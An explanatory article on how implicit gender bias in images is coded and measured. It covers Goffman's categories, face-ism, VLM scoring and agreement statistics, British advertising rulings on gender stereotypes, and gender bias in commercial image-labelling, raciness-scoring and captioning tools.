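# Detecting implicit gender bias in images: scene composition, visual metaphor and the limits of automated analysis

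## What implicit gender bias in a picture is, and how its detection is scored

Implicit gender bias in an image is a difference in how it portrays women and men, conveyed through staging, framing or symbolism rather than stated openly. For example, an advertisement might show a standing man explaining a machine to a seated woman, with no insult and a caption that mentions only the price. Any bias would lie in the arrangement of the scene. Sociologists and psychologists have recorded such cues by hand since the 1970s, usually with a codebook, a set of written rules for which features of a picture to note and how. More recently, researchers have tried to detect the cues by machine, often with vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text together.

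Presence, or how often each gender appears in a set of pictures, is easier to measure than portrayal, or how each gender appears. A set can be balanced in presence and very unequal in portrayal. Mager and Helgeson (2010), in *Fifty Years of Advertising Images*, coded 7,912 people in 3,212 advertisements published in seven American magazines between 1950 and 2000. Women made up 50.3% of all the people but 88.4% of those in suggestive poses. Rapanot, Paragas and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Gender by the Column Inch*, likewise found little inequality in the number of characters in 256 Philippine newspaper advertisements, and turned to a closer reading of the characters themselves. For image search, *Representativeness and face-ism* (Ulloa, Richter and colleagues, 2022) measures presence by how often women appear in gender-neutral results, and portrayal by how large their faces are relative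 to their bodies.

Both measures depend on perceived gender, which is the gender a viewer or program assigns to a figure based on appearance. It may differ from the person's gender identity.

It also matters whether a claim concerns one image or a collection. A single photograph of a woman cooking proves little, but a thousand kitchen photographs with no man at the stove show a pattern. What that pattern means depends on where the collection came from. A thousand pictures from one women's magazine support a narrower conclusion than a thousand from a general picture agency. Some pictures can carry a bias on their own, typically because a woman and a man appear in the same frame but are staged differently.

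The difference matters in practice for automated analysis. A program that misreads one photograph in ten can still estimate the pattern across a collection reasonably well, provided that its mistakes fall equally on women and men, but averaging can't correct a mistake when the program is judging a single photograph.

### Goffman's categories

Most codebooks for portrayal derive from *Gender Advertisements*, a 1979 book by the sociologist Erving Goffman. He examined nearly 400 advertisements, according to *Images of Men and Women in Mobile Phone Advertisements* (Döring and Pöschl, 2006), and argued that they exaggerate the gender roles of ordinary life. His evidence was small gestures, which he sorted into six categories. MIT OpenCourseWare has a list of the book's photographs, which gives an idea of his material.

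*Relative size* is the use of height, girth or elevation to mark the more important person. In one of Goffman's pictures, which shows only men, a grey-haired man in a suit bends over two others seated at a table, and his height marks his rank. Goffman claimed that in advertisements with both sexes, the man usually has the greater height.

*Feminine touch* means fingers that trace, cradle or barely brush an object rather than gripping it, as a working hand would. For example, a pair of elegant hands displays a glass perfume bottle. It also includes self-touch, as when a woman wrapped in gauze looks upwards and embraces her own neck.

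*Function ranking* appears when a man and a woman do something together and the man takes the executive role. For example, in a picture of a family building a sandcastle, the father pats the top into place, the mother helps the small son at the edge of the frame, and the daughter is barely visible behind the mound.

*The family* concerns who stands close to whom. Goffman thought that advertisements pair mothers with daughters and fathers with sons. A typical example would be a group portrait in which mother and daughter lean together while the father rests a hand on his son's shoulder.

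*Ritualisation of subordination* covers lowered or unsteady postures, such as lying on a bed or floor, bending one knee or tilting the head. An example is a woman lying on a sofa beside a standing man.

*Licensed withdrawal* is mental absence from the scene. The figure gazes into space, puts a finger to her lips, peers out from behind an object or gives way to emotion, which implies that someone else is watching over the situation.

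These categories overlap with objectification, which means showing a person as an object to look at or use. They leave out visual metaphor, in which a picture likens a woman to something else.

Goffman chose his pictures to illustrate an idea and did not sample them, so his book cannot be used to estimate how common the displays are. To measure that, later researchers had to turn his descriptions into signs that two people could count separately and reach the same total. Mager and Helgeson did this for four of the six categories. Two graduate students, a woman and a man, coded the advertisements. They first answered a yes/no question about each one, for example whether it showed licensed withdrawal. If it did, they counted the people who showed each sign, such as fingers to the mouth, a dreamy look into space or snuggling up.

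*Visual Gender Stereotypes (Advertisement, Social Media)* (Döring, 2022) gives a codebook for all six and, where available, reliability figures from a study of 500 Instagram selfies. The table shows these beside the magazine figures. The magazine figures use proportional reduction in loss and the selfie figures use Cohen's kappa, explained below. Both statistics account for chance agreement, but they use different formulas, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful.

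| Category | What coders record | Agreement, magazine adverts | Agreement, selfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size | One person taller, broader or higher in the frame | Not coded | None available |
| Feminine touch | Tracing, cradling or barely touching; self-touch | 0.95 (use of hands of any kind) | 0.79 |
| Function ranking | One person leads or instructs, another assists | 0.73 | None available |
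| The family | Closeness between parents and children | Not coded | No numerical code yet |
| Ritualisation of subordination | Lying, sitting or standing; tilted or bent posture | 0.72 | 1.00 for lying, sitting or standing; 0.90 for imbalance |
| Licensed withdrawal | Gaze away from the scene or camera; loss of control | 0.75 | 1.00 for gaze; 1.00 for loss of control |

For the magazines, the two coders agreed less when the task required more interpretation. Their agreement, measured here by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.97 and 0.98 when they counted men and women, but only just cleared the study's minimum of 0.70 when they judged whether someone was subordinate or withdrawn. The 0.95 for hands is less impressive than it looks because it covers only whether the advertisement shows hands in use.

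The perfect reliability scores for selfies also need careful interpretation. Goffman's withdrawal is a state of mind, but Döring's codebook partly replaces it with a gaze directed away from the camera, which anyone can check. A man scanning the horizon and a woman lost in a daydream therefore get the same code. Narrowing a category this way makes coding more reliable but loses some of the category's meaning. The codebook gives no reliability figures for categories that describe a relation between people, such as function ranking, though these probably matter most for bias within a single image.

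Counting Goffman's categories in advertisements supported some of his expectations but not others. Mager and Helgeson found about 0.21 women in subordinate or supported poses per advertisement in 1950–1960 and 0.32 in 1985–2000, while the rate for men barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.10. Over the same period, men in the executive role fell from 0.026 to 0.009 per advertisement. The more visible inequality of roles therefore shrank as the less visible inequality of posture grew. Practical, gripping touch, which Goffman associated with men, showed no significant overall difference between the sexes. The study's rates include only advertisements on which both coders agreed that the category was present, so they leave out the hardest pictures. The seven magazines were a convenience sample.

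### Face-ism and the placement of figures

Two other cues need less interpretation than Goffman's, because a ruler can measure them.

Face-ism is the tendency of pictures to emphasise men's faces and women's bodies. Archer and colleagues coined the term in 1983. The standard index compares the face with the body, though people often describe face-ism as how much of the frame the face fills. The coder measures the head from crown to chin and divides that by the visible height of the whole figure, from the crown down to the lowest point shown. A head 20 millimetres high on a figure visible for 80 millimetres scores 0.25. A picture that shows only a head scores 1.

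*Self-presentation in Online Professional Networks* (Sczesny and Kaufmann, 2018) reports that Archer's team found a higher face-ism index for men than for women in American newspapers, artworks, photographs from abroad and amateur drawings. *Face-ism and Objectification in Mainstream and LGBT Magazines* (Cheek, 2016) reports that the finding held in magazines from the United States and eleven other countries and in 600 years of art. Archer's team interpreted the difference as a sign that Western societies value men for intellect and women for looks.

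Later evidence is more mixed. Čuš Babič, Ropert and Musil (2018), in *Revealing faces*, measured 2,754 Instagram selfies from six cities and found an average index of 0.62 for men and 0.58 for women. The difference was statistically significant in Berlin, London and São Paulo, but not in Bangkok, Moscow or New York. They also cite a study of politicians' official photographs in 25 countries, which found the usual bias in 15 and the reverse in three. Two coders agreed almost perfectly on the index (an alpha of 0.99), but its effect on viewers is less settled. Experiments consistently show that people judge a person with a more prominent face to be more dominant, while results for perceived intelligence conflict.

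The selfies also show how a real difference across a collection can be useless for judging one picture. Individual values varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.2 in each group. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a man's selfie picked at random has a higher index than a woman's only about 57% of the time, which is too weak a basis for calling a particular portrait biased.

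Men and women may also crop pictures of themselves differently. Sczesny and Kaufmann took standard half-body photographs of 61 students and asked them to crop their own for a professional networking site. The men cropped to an average index of 0.58 and the women to 0.51, although the original photographs had shown slightly more of the women's faces. The study was small and the result only just reached significance (p = 0.042), but the design rules out the photographer as the cause of the difference.

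Automating a measure can change what it captures. *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies* (2020) used software to draw a box around each face in popular films. The median face took up 3.8% of the frame, with almost no difference between women and men. According to the paper, this result should not be read as a refutation of face-ism, because the software measured the face against the frame and did not locate the body. A small head filmed up close and a large head filmed from farther away can take up the same share of the frame.

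Left-right placement rests on a theory about reading direction. In *Groups in space*, Maass, Suitner and colleagues (2009) proposed that people who read from left to right imagine action as moving the same way, and so put whoever seems more agentic (more inclined to act and pursue goals) on the viewer's left. They tested this in three ways. In over 200 images of male-female pairs, men appeared on the left more often than chance would predict, but only in couples where people perceived the man as more agentic. When 40 participants drew a man and a woman, those who held the stereotype of male agency tended to draw the man on the left. In a third test, with 61 participants, Italian speakers tended to place men to the left of women and young people to the left of old people, while Arabic speakers, who read from right to left, tended to do the opposite.

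The reversal is the most persuasive part because it is hard to explain by anything about men and women themselves. The evidence from images is more limited. *Dominant characters on the left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Adam stood on the left of Eve in 62% of the paintings and Gomez Addams on the left of Morticia in 82% of their pictures. The analysis included only two other couples, the Flintstones and the Simpsons, whom survey respondents rated as about equal in agency.

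In a chapter of Bettinsoli and Suitner's *Wandering in Social Cognition* (2025), Caterina Suitner and Magdalena Formanowicz call the evidence that placement affects viewers less robust than the evidence that stereotypes shape placement. They cite an experiment in which German participants blamed a woman more for being sexually harassed when she appeared on the left of the picture. They also report that the tendency to turn male sitters rightward in portraits has declined over time. Vertical placement may also affect viewers. In experiments described in an article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, seeing magazine pages with men placed above women modestly increased people's endorsement of gender stereotypes, compared with seeing women placed above men.

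The example of the Arabic speakers shows that the same arrangement can be evidence of bias in one country and evidence against it in another. A detector would therefore need to know who made the picture and for whom.

### How a vision-language model handles a picture

Researchers use two main kinds of VLM for this work. Contrastive encoders score how well a picture matches a sentence, and generative models answer questions about a picture in text. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers build both.

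The best-known contrastive encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with captions from the web. Each training step adjusts both networks on a batch of images and captions so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch. CLIP learns concepts such as "woman" and "kitchen" only from these pairings, so it picks up whatever regularities help to match images with captions, including any stereotypes in the way people caption pictures.

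To use the trained model on a photograph, a researcher:

1. writes candidate sentences, such as "a woman giving instructions" and "a woman receiving instructions";
2. runs the photograph through the image network and each sentence through the text network;
3. computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each sentence vector, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles;
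4. if a probability is needed, divides each similarity by a small constant called the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum over all the sentences.

If the similarities are 0.27 and 0.25 and the temperature is 0.01, the scaled values are 27 and 25, and the first sentence gets a probability of about 0.88. A difference of only 0.02 in similarity then looks like a confident verdict. The probabilities only compare these two sentences, so even a photograph of a woman asleep would get probabilities that add up to 1. The score also covers the whole picture, so it doesn't show which part of the scene raised it.

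A generative VLM can answer a direct question about a picture, such as "Who is giving instructions in this picture?" In a common design, an image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into vectors. Another trained component converts these into the kind of vectors a language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and the question as one sequence, calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. To score the answer, the researcher has to turn it into a label, usually by asking the model for "yes" or "no" or for a choice from a list. The model can also give a reason, but it produces the reason by the same word-by-word process, so a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that the feature it names determined the answer.

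Composition is difficult for both kinds. Bordes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most VLMs of the time handled spatial relations poorly and that many did not properly account for word order. A model that ignores word order may not distinguish "a man watches a woman" from "a woman watches a man", since both contain the same words. Models have improved a great deal since then, but many published experiments on gender bias used models of that generation.

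### Scoring the answers

Suppose two coders each review the same 100 images and flag 20 as biased. They both flag 12 of the same images, so each flags eight that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 72.

| | Coder B flags | Coder B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A flags | 12 | 8 |
| Coder A does not flag | 8 | 72 |

They gave the same answer on 12 + 72 = 84 images, an observed agreement of 0.84. Most of that agreement comes from the 72 images that neither flagged. Two people who each flagged 20 images at random would both flag a given image with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both pass over it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68.

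Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value depends on how common the flags are. If each coder had flagged 50 images and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68.

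Kappa treats the two coders as equals. When researchers test a program they usually take human labels as the truth and ask how well the program recovers them. Precision is the share of the program's flags that are right. Recall is the share of the true cases that it flags. A cautious program that flags one obvious image can have perfect precision and dreadful recall, so researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

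F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays low if either is low. A researcher using a contrastive encoder must also choose the similarity above which an image is flagged. Raising that threshold usually increases precision, but recall always falls or stays the same.

An F1 score means little without knowing what share of the images are biased. If that share is p, a program that flags every image has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Its kappa against the human labels is 0. The program's F1 is 0.5/1.25 = 0.40 if a quarter of the images are biased, and 0.67 if half are. Flagging a random share q of the images does worse. Its expected precision is p and its expected recall is q, which gives an F1 of roughly 2pq/(p + q), and this rises with q. Flagging everything is therefore the best strategy that ignores the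 images, which makes it the natural baseline for F1.

Some studies instead report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for biased images and the F1 for unbiased ones. The program that flags every image has an F1 of zero on the unbiased ones, so its score drops from 0.40 to 0.20.

All of these scores are calculated as if the reference labels were correct, but for implicit bias the labels come from people who often disagree. Some datasets use soft labels, which record the spread of opinion. Most give each image a single verdict, which limits what a high or low score can mean. In the example above, a program that reproduced coder A's flags exactly would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.60 against coder B.

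## Three British rulings on gender stereotypes in advertisements

Advertising regulators have to give one verdict on a picture even when viewers disagree about it, and they often publish their reasons. Britain's advertising regulator is the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an independent body that the advertising industry created. On 14 August 2019 it published its first rulings under a new rule on gender stereotypes. It banned television advertisements for a Volkswagen electric car and Philadelphia soft cheese, and cleared one for Buxton bottled water. Nobody in the three advertisements says what women or men can or cannot do, so the ASA had to base its reasoning largely on the staging.

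### The rule and the evidence behind it

The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code for non-broadcast advertising, and its sister committee BCAP writes the broadcast code. Since 14 June 2019, both codes have banned gender stereotypes that are likely to be harmful or to cause "serious or widespread offence".

The rule followed an ASA review, *Depictions, Perceptions and Harm*. According to the ASA's *Ban on harmful gender stereotypes in ads comes into force*, the review found evidence that harmful stereotypes can restrict people's choices, aspirations and opportunities, and that some advertising reinforces them. The committees conceded in CAP's *Advertising guidance on depicting gender stereotypes likely to cause harm* that such stereotypes are not endemic in advertising and that other influences also reinforce them. Craig Jones, the ASA's director of communications, described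 the harm as building up "cumulatively and over time" (O'Malley, 2019, *Gender stereotype advertising bans set 'concerning' precedent, say advertisers*).

The evidence therefore covers many advertisements over many years, but each ruling is about only one. CAP tries to connect the two by describing 13 scenarios that would probably break the rule, such as a family making a mess that only the woman cleans up. Advertisers may still show a woman cleaning or a man doing DIY, but they should avoid suggesting that a role belongs to one gender alone, is the only one open to that gender, or is something another gender never does. The ASA considers each advertisement as a whole and in context, usually from the viewpoint of the people it stereotypes.

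### Volkswagen: the woman beside the pram

Three viewers complained that the advertisement for the eGolf showed men having adventures and a woman looking after a child. During the second and third of its four scenes, text on the screen reads "When we learn to adapt" and "we can achieve anything". The table gives the two sides' readings of the advertisement, taken from the ASA's ruling, *Volkswagen Group UK Ltd*.

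| Scene | Volkswagen's reading | The ASA's reading |
|---|---|---|
| In a tent on a sheer cliff, a man switches off the light and closes the flap while a woman sleeps | She is relaxed and comfortable in a hostile place | Both must have climbed the cliff, but she is asleep and many viewers would miss her |
| Two male astronauts float in a spaceship | They do mundane things, such as eating an apple, and only the setting is extraordinary | An extraordinary and adventurous scientific career |
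| A male athlete with a prosthetic leg does the long jump | Paralympic sport is not a stereotypical role for one gender | An extraordinary physical activity |
| A woman reads on a bench beside a pram as the car passes | A new baby is a life-changing adaptation that many viewers share; the scene also shows how quiet the car is | A stereotypical caring role in a mundane setting, there to show how quiet the car is |

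The advertisement shows four men and two women, plus a third astronaut in the background whose gender the ASA thought too unclear to tell. The ASA gave little weight to the sleeping climber. Her shot was short and followed the man's movements, and the complainants had not noticed her. A coder using Goffman's categories would record her as lying down, but the ASA also considered whether an ordinary viewer would see her at all.

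Volkswagen reasonably replied that if reaching for a drinks bottle in space is adventurous, so is sleeping on a cliff face. The ASA's answer depends heavily on its prediction that viewers would overlook the woman, and the only viewers it cited in support were the three who had complained.

The scene with the pram would probably have been acceptable alone, since the guidance allows advertisers to show a woman in a stereotypical role. The ASA agreed that becoming a parent requires significant adaptation, but it objected to where the scene came in the sequence. The earlier scenes and the text had established a theme of achievement in difficult circumstances, with men most prominent. The advertisement then moved to a quiet bench and showed the product for the first time. The ASA thought that the mother and baby there illustrated the car's silence rather than another example of achievement, and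 that viewers would see a direct contrast between active men and women who were passive or caring for a child.

In Wiggin's *Driving change*, a commentary published that week, a lawyer agreed with the ban, but only after watching the advertisement. The lawyer thought the verdict might have been different if women had visibly carried out tasks before the text appeared, or if the last scene had shown a man with the pram. Replacing the woman on the bench with a man would leave the first three scenes untouched, so a program that scored every frame separately and averaged the results could easily miss the importance of that change.

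### Philadelphia and Buxton

The Philadelphia advertisement drew 128 complaints, according to Wiggin. It opens with a woman handing a baby to a man. He meets another new father at a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries the food. While the two men choose their lunch, their babies travel away on the belt. The fathers retrieve them, and one says "Let's not tell mum".

The advertisement reverses a stereotype if judged only by who does what, because two men are looking after babies. Mondelez, the manufacturer, said it had chosen fathers for that reason, and that swapping the gender roles would not alter the message about how desirable the cheese was. In *Mondelez UK Ltd*, the ASA accepted much of this defence. It agreed that the scene was light-hearted, that the babies did not seem to be in danger, that new parents of either gender are inexperienced, and that parents of both genders joke about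 not telling the other parent.

The ASA nevertheless upheld the complaints because of how the opening and ending worked together. The mother hands over the baby, the men lose track of the children, and the last line makes her the person who must not find out. Although she is on screen only briefly, the fathers fall short of the standard she sets. The ASA also thought the joke worked because the audience already knew the stereotype of the hapless father. This is a good answer to Mondelez's point about swapping the roles, because viewers would not bring the same stereotype to a scene with two distracted mothers, even if it could sell the same cheese.

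The Buxton advertisement sounds more conventional when described. It follows a female ballet dancer, a male drummer and a male rower, and in *Nestlé UK Ltd* the ASA acknowledges that people associate ballet with women and drumming and rowing with men. Five viewers complained. Nestlé, which owns Buxton, replied that the three were real people and that it had defined them by the difficulties they had overcome.

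Here the staging helped the advertiser. The dancer first appears as a child and then practises in a studio as an adult. The drummer moves from a school gym to a stage, and the rower from exercise machines to a river. A voice-over about starting at the bottom and pushing upwards applies to all three. The ASA concluded that viewers would notice their equal drive and talent more than their occupations, and that the three skills looked equally demanding. A classifier that labelled only the activities would label all three people as stereotypes and would not capture the reason the ASA cleared the advertisement.

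### Clearcast's disagreement

Clearcast, which routinely makes this kind of judgement when it vets television advertisements before broadcast, defended all three. It argued that the Philadelphia fathers had a momentary lapse because they were tired and new to the job, and that their gender had nothing to do with it. Wiggin reports that Clearcast considered the Volkswagen advertisement balanced, with men and women in a variety of roles. On Buxton, Clearcast agreed with the ASA, describing the dancer as tough and athletic, "neither delicate nor dainty".

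After the rulings, Clearcast said the ASA's interpretation went further than it had expected. Its managing director, Chris Mundy, distinguished clear cases, such as an advertisement suggesting that boys can't be nurses, from "more subtle messages" that the ASA now treated as able to change an advertisement's overall balance. O'Malley also quotes Phil Smith of the advertisers' association ISBA, which had sat on the working group that developed the rule. Smith thought the two bans went beyond the rule's intent. The trade publication WARC reports that Richard Lindsay of the advertising agencies' body, the IPA, called the decisions "surprising and concerning". The Fawcett Society, which campaigns for gender equality, welcomed them.

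The two sides mostly agreed about what was on the screen but disagreed about what viewers would notice and how they would interpret it. Clearer pictures or a better object detector would not settle that disagreement. The advertisers' groups and Clearcast also had interests of their own, and Clearcast was defending advertisements it had already approved.

The rulings can't show how often trained reviewers disagree in general. The ASA investigates only a small selection of advertisements, usually after a complaint. In a sample made up only of advertisements that Clearcast had approved, Cohen's kappa between the two bodies would be zero even if the ASA cleared most of them. Measuring their agreement would require both to judge the same sample independently, including advertisements that Clearcast had rejected.

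### Later rulings and the same test

The committees reviewed the rule after 12 months and kept its wording and that of the guidance, according to CAP's *Gender stereotyping rule and guidance*. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2021) dates the outcome to 17 December 2020. The committees added an explanation that the rule can also apply to sexualisation, objectification and body image, which clarified its scope without changing the test for stereotypical roles. CAP's current advice to advertisers, *Harm and offence gender stereotypes*, still explains the test by contrasting the Volkswagen and Buxton rulings.

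In September 2019 the ASA cleared an advertisement for Foster's lager in which men avoided commitment and women were desperate to settle down. CAP explains that familiar characters from a long-running campaign were giving absurd advice, so viewers would probably recognise a parody. Humour had not been enough to clear the Philadelphia advertisement. A reviewer therefore needs to know something about the earlier Foster's advertisements to tell the two cases apart.

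The number of people shown can also affect a ruling. In 2021 the ASA cleared a footcare advertisement in which a woman put a male podiatrist's technical language into everyday terms. *Walk the line*, a commentary by another law firm, Simkins, reports that the ASA thought it important that only one person of each gender appeared, since this suggested that neither role was exclusive to a gender. This argument is debatable, because the only expert is a man and the only interpreter is a woman, and a viewer could just as easily conclude that each role belongs to one gender.

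A more persuasive example is the retailer JML, which lost a case over a cleaning tool advertisement in 2021 and then made a new one with a male presenter. CMS's *ASA wipes out cleaning ad showing harmful gender stereotypes* reports that JML thought this gave a better gender balance and that Clearcast again found no breach. The ASA upheld the complaint in March 2024. Burges Salmon's *ASA rules against cleaning ad on portrayal of harmful gender stereotypes* explains that the man demonstrated the tool as an employee, while several women described using it. A female host mostly watched and assisted him. Adding a man had improved presence but created a new inequality in portrayal, which Goffman would have called function ranking.

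### What the ASA monitors by machine

The ASA also runs an AI-based Active Ad Monitoring system. It captures online advertisements from social media, search engines and websites, using public sources, the ASA's own tools and proprietary datasets. Machine-learning models, including large language models, pick out advertisements that are relevant to a topic or may break a particular rule. According to an ASA briefing note, the organisation's experts receive an organised list each week with an explanation of each potential problem, and they decide whether to act.

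The system processed 28 million advertisements in 2024 and 59.6 million in 2025. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* attributes 68 of the formal rulings published in 2025 to cases that its data science work identified. That was about 23% of the 298 rulings the ASA published after formal investigation that year.

The ASA's alcohol trial comes closest to the kind of reasoning in the 2019 rulings. Its *Pulse report alcohol advertising* describes how language models assessed the text and images of nearly 6,000 advertisements against a whole section of the code. Osborne Clarke adds that the ASA supplied examples from past rulings and principles its experts use. About 96% of the advertisements appeared to comply, and experts reviewed the ones the system flagged. This kind of review can show how many flags are correct, but estimating recall would also require people to check advertisements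 the system passed. Many of the problems involved missing information about alcohol content, and a test for that is much easier to specify than a test for whether a sleeping climber looks passive.

The ASA could give a model its gender guidance and rulings in the same way, but it has not said in its reports whether it has done so. Gender stereotypes are not among the monitoring topics named in ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* or on the ASA's current web page, *Active Ad Monitoring system*. Those lists are not exhaustive, and the ASA did not specify what its 2025 project on "offence" covered. The ASA's director of data science, Adam Davison, wrote in the annual report that AI tools cannot replace many of the "subtle and subjective judgements" that its staff make.

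The ASA has proactively monitored one area of gender portrayal, the objectification of women in in-app advertisements. For *Online ad supply pathway of in app ads that harmfully objectify women*, it worked with the consultancy White Bullet to record advertisements shown to artificial user profiles in 14 mobile games between February and May 2024. Among 5,923 showings, they found eight different advertisements that objectified women, seven of which appeared to child profiles. The ASA reports this as 0.14% of showings, but it divided the number of distinct advertisements by the number of showings, so the figure would be too low if any of the eight appeared more than once. The objectification was also overt. In one animation, a teacher bent over in front of a pupil, and the player was invited to look.

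Complaints still lead to rulings under the rule. Osborne Clarke (2026) describes one from 27 May 2026, made after a single complaint, against an online listing for a radiator shelf that read "Girls can also install it easily".

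## Image-labelling services and photographs of women

Automated analyses of pictures often start with a program that labels or captions each one. A researcher then compares the words used for women with the words used for men. The comparison is fair only if the program describes both genders in the same way. If it mentions hair mainly when the person is a woman, the researcher will find a difference that isn't in the photographs.

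### Portraits from the US Congress

This problem is older than today's chatbots. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have sold image-labelling services to the public since 2016. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested mainly Google's Cloud Vision on two sets of pictures connected with members of the 115th Congress. The first set contained official portraits, in which everyone has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera, usually in front of a plain background. The second contained 198,170 images that the members posted on Twitter between January 2017 and June 2018.

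The team first checked whether the labels were true, using only those to which the service had given a confidence of at least 0.75. Paid crowd workers saw five labels for each of 9,250 of the Twitter images, some from the service and some taken at random from other images, and selected those that applied. At least three people checked each image. They mostly accepted the service's labels and rejected the random ones.

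The researchers then sorted the labels for the portraits into types and estimated how many of each type a portrait received, adjusting for race, age and party. Women received about 5.3 labels for physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men. Men received more labels for occupation, 4.7 compared with 3.0 for women. Men also received more clothing labels, so the service did label men's appearance too.

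"Television presenter" was the only occupation the service gave to women more often than to men. It more often labelled men "spokesperson" or "military officer". Amazon's service labelled men "attorney" and "executive" and some of the women "girl" or "kid", although everyone in the set was at least 34. Microsoft's service was generally less accurate and returned "cake" and "kitchen" for portraits that contained neither.

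Google's service also failed to detect women more often than men. Its person detector recognised 85.8% of the men and 75.5% of the women in the portraits. In the Twitter images, it detected 45.3% of the men and 25.8% of the women whom human coders saw.

### Why true labels can give a biased description

A labelling service returns only a handful of the thousands of true statements that could describe a photograph. Suppose that a congresswoman and a congressman both have brown hair, and the service returns "brown hair" for her and "official" for him. A human checker will approve both labels, so precision is perfect. The bias is in recall, because the service omits her job and his hair colour.

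Schwemmer and colleagues therefore used conditional demographic parity, which requires that, among pictures containing a feature, the label for it appear equally often for women and men. This standard requires an independent check of who has the feature, so the researchers counted the portraits with visible hair by hand. Women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, yet the label "hairstyle" appeared on more than half of the women's portraits and very few of the men's.

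Smiles are an even clearer example. The service applied the label to more than 90% of the congresswomen and fewer than 25% of the congressmen, whereas the researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling. The service's figure for women was about right, and nearly all of the error came from men's smiles that it didn't label. Testing only women's portraits would not have revealed the problem. However, Schwemmer and colleagues advise against relying on this label, because people disagree about what counts as a smile.

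The same labelling patterns could mislead anyone who studied the tweets. About 5% of the images that congresswomen posted had the label "girl", against 1.5% of those that congressmen posted. The women may simply have been posting pictures of themselves rather than more pictures of girls, because the service had also labelled portraits of adult congresswomen "girl". The researchers concluded that the labels were too biased to support claims about how male and female politicians use pictures. Google has changed the service since then, and it dropped gender labels in 2020.

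### Scores for "raciness"

Some services also score pictures for sexual suggestiveness, which companies call raciness. Social media platforms can use this score to limit who sees a post. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and reported that women scored higher than men in comparable pictures.

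| Photograph | Microsoft's raciness score |
|---|---|
| Two men in underwear | 14% |
| Two women in underwear | 96% |
| Mauro in long trousers with a bare chest | Below 22% |
| Mauro wearing a bra | 97% |
| Mauro with a bra held next to him | 99% |

The pictures of Mauro are better evidence than the pair in underwear. Photographs of different people can also differ in pose, lighting and how much the clothes cover, but here the man was the same and adding the bra changed the result. The tool seems to have reacted to the garment rather than to the wearer's body or gender. In practice this still penalises women, since they are the ones who usually wear bras. Microsoft's tool also rated a US National Cancer Institute photograph of a clinical breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classed it as explicit nudity.

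Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, disputed the conclusion, saying that initial results did not suggest disproportionately more false positives for women. Google said it was continuing to improve its classifiers. Amazon said that its service only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and doesn't decide what is appropriate.

The investigation shows that striking failures occurred, but not how common they were or how large the difference between women and men was. The article doesn't explain how the journalists chose the photographs or matched women with men, and it gives no overall rate. Crampton's reply also came without published figures. To calculate a false-positive rate, someone must first decide which pictures really are racy, and Abeba Birhane, a researcher who studies large image datasets, told the newspaper that any single definition would be contested.

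The journalists also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the picture of the women got eight views and the picture of the men got 655. The difference fits their suspicion that the score limited the reach of the women's picture, but one pair of posts can't rule out other causes, and LinkedIn did not confirm the suspicion.

Other investigators have used these scores to compare search results. *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), a report by the German broadcaster DW, analysed more than 20,000 images and websites and found that searches for "Brazilian women" or "Thai women" were more likely than searches for "American women" to return pictures that Google's own software rated as racy. This comparison still holds if the software overrates all pictures of women equally. But if it overrates pictures of beachwear, for example, some of the difference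 could come from clothing rather than from how suggestive the pictures are.

### Chatbots and fashion photographs

Chatbots now write whole captions, so they have more choice in what to mention. Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025), in *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok in Spanish. They collected 300 captions by having each chatbot caption 25 fashion photographs of women and 25 of men twice, in a new chat each time.

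The prompt for GPT-4o and Grok asked for a description of "the person" in the image. Copilot always answered that prompt in gender-neutral terms, so the researchers changed the wording for Copilot to "the man or woman". This gave Copilot a gender cue, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those of the other two.

| Gender in the captions, combined for each image | GPT-4o | Copilot | Grok |
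|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the dataset's category | 88% | 44% | 90% |
| Different | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| None given | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Villalba-Osés and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Grok reinforce stereotypes more than Copilot does, but their sample gives little support for this. In 43 of the 50 photographs, the person's clothes and hair matched the stereotype for their gender, so a caption that correctly called a woman a woman also counted as stereotypical. Only four photographs showed someone whose appearance went against the stereotype. GPT-4o gave no gender for the three men in this group and called the one woman a man, but four photographs are far too few to establish a pattern.

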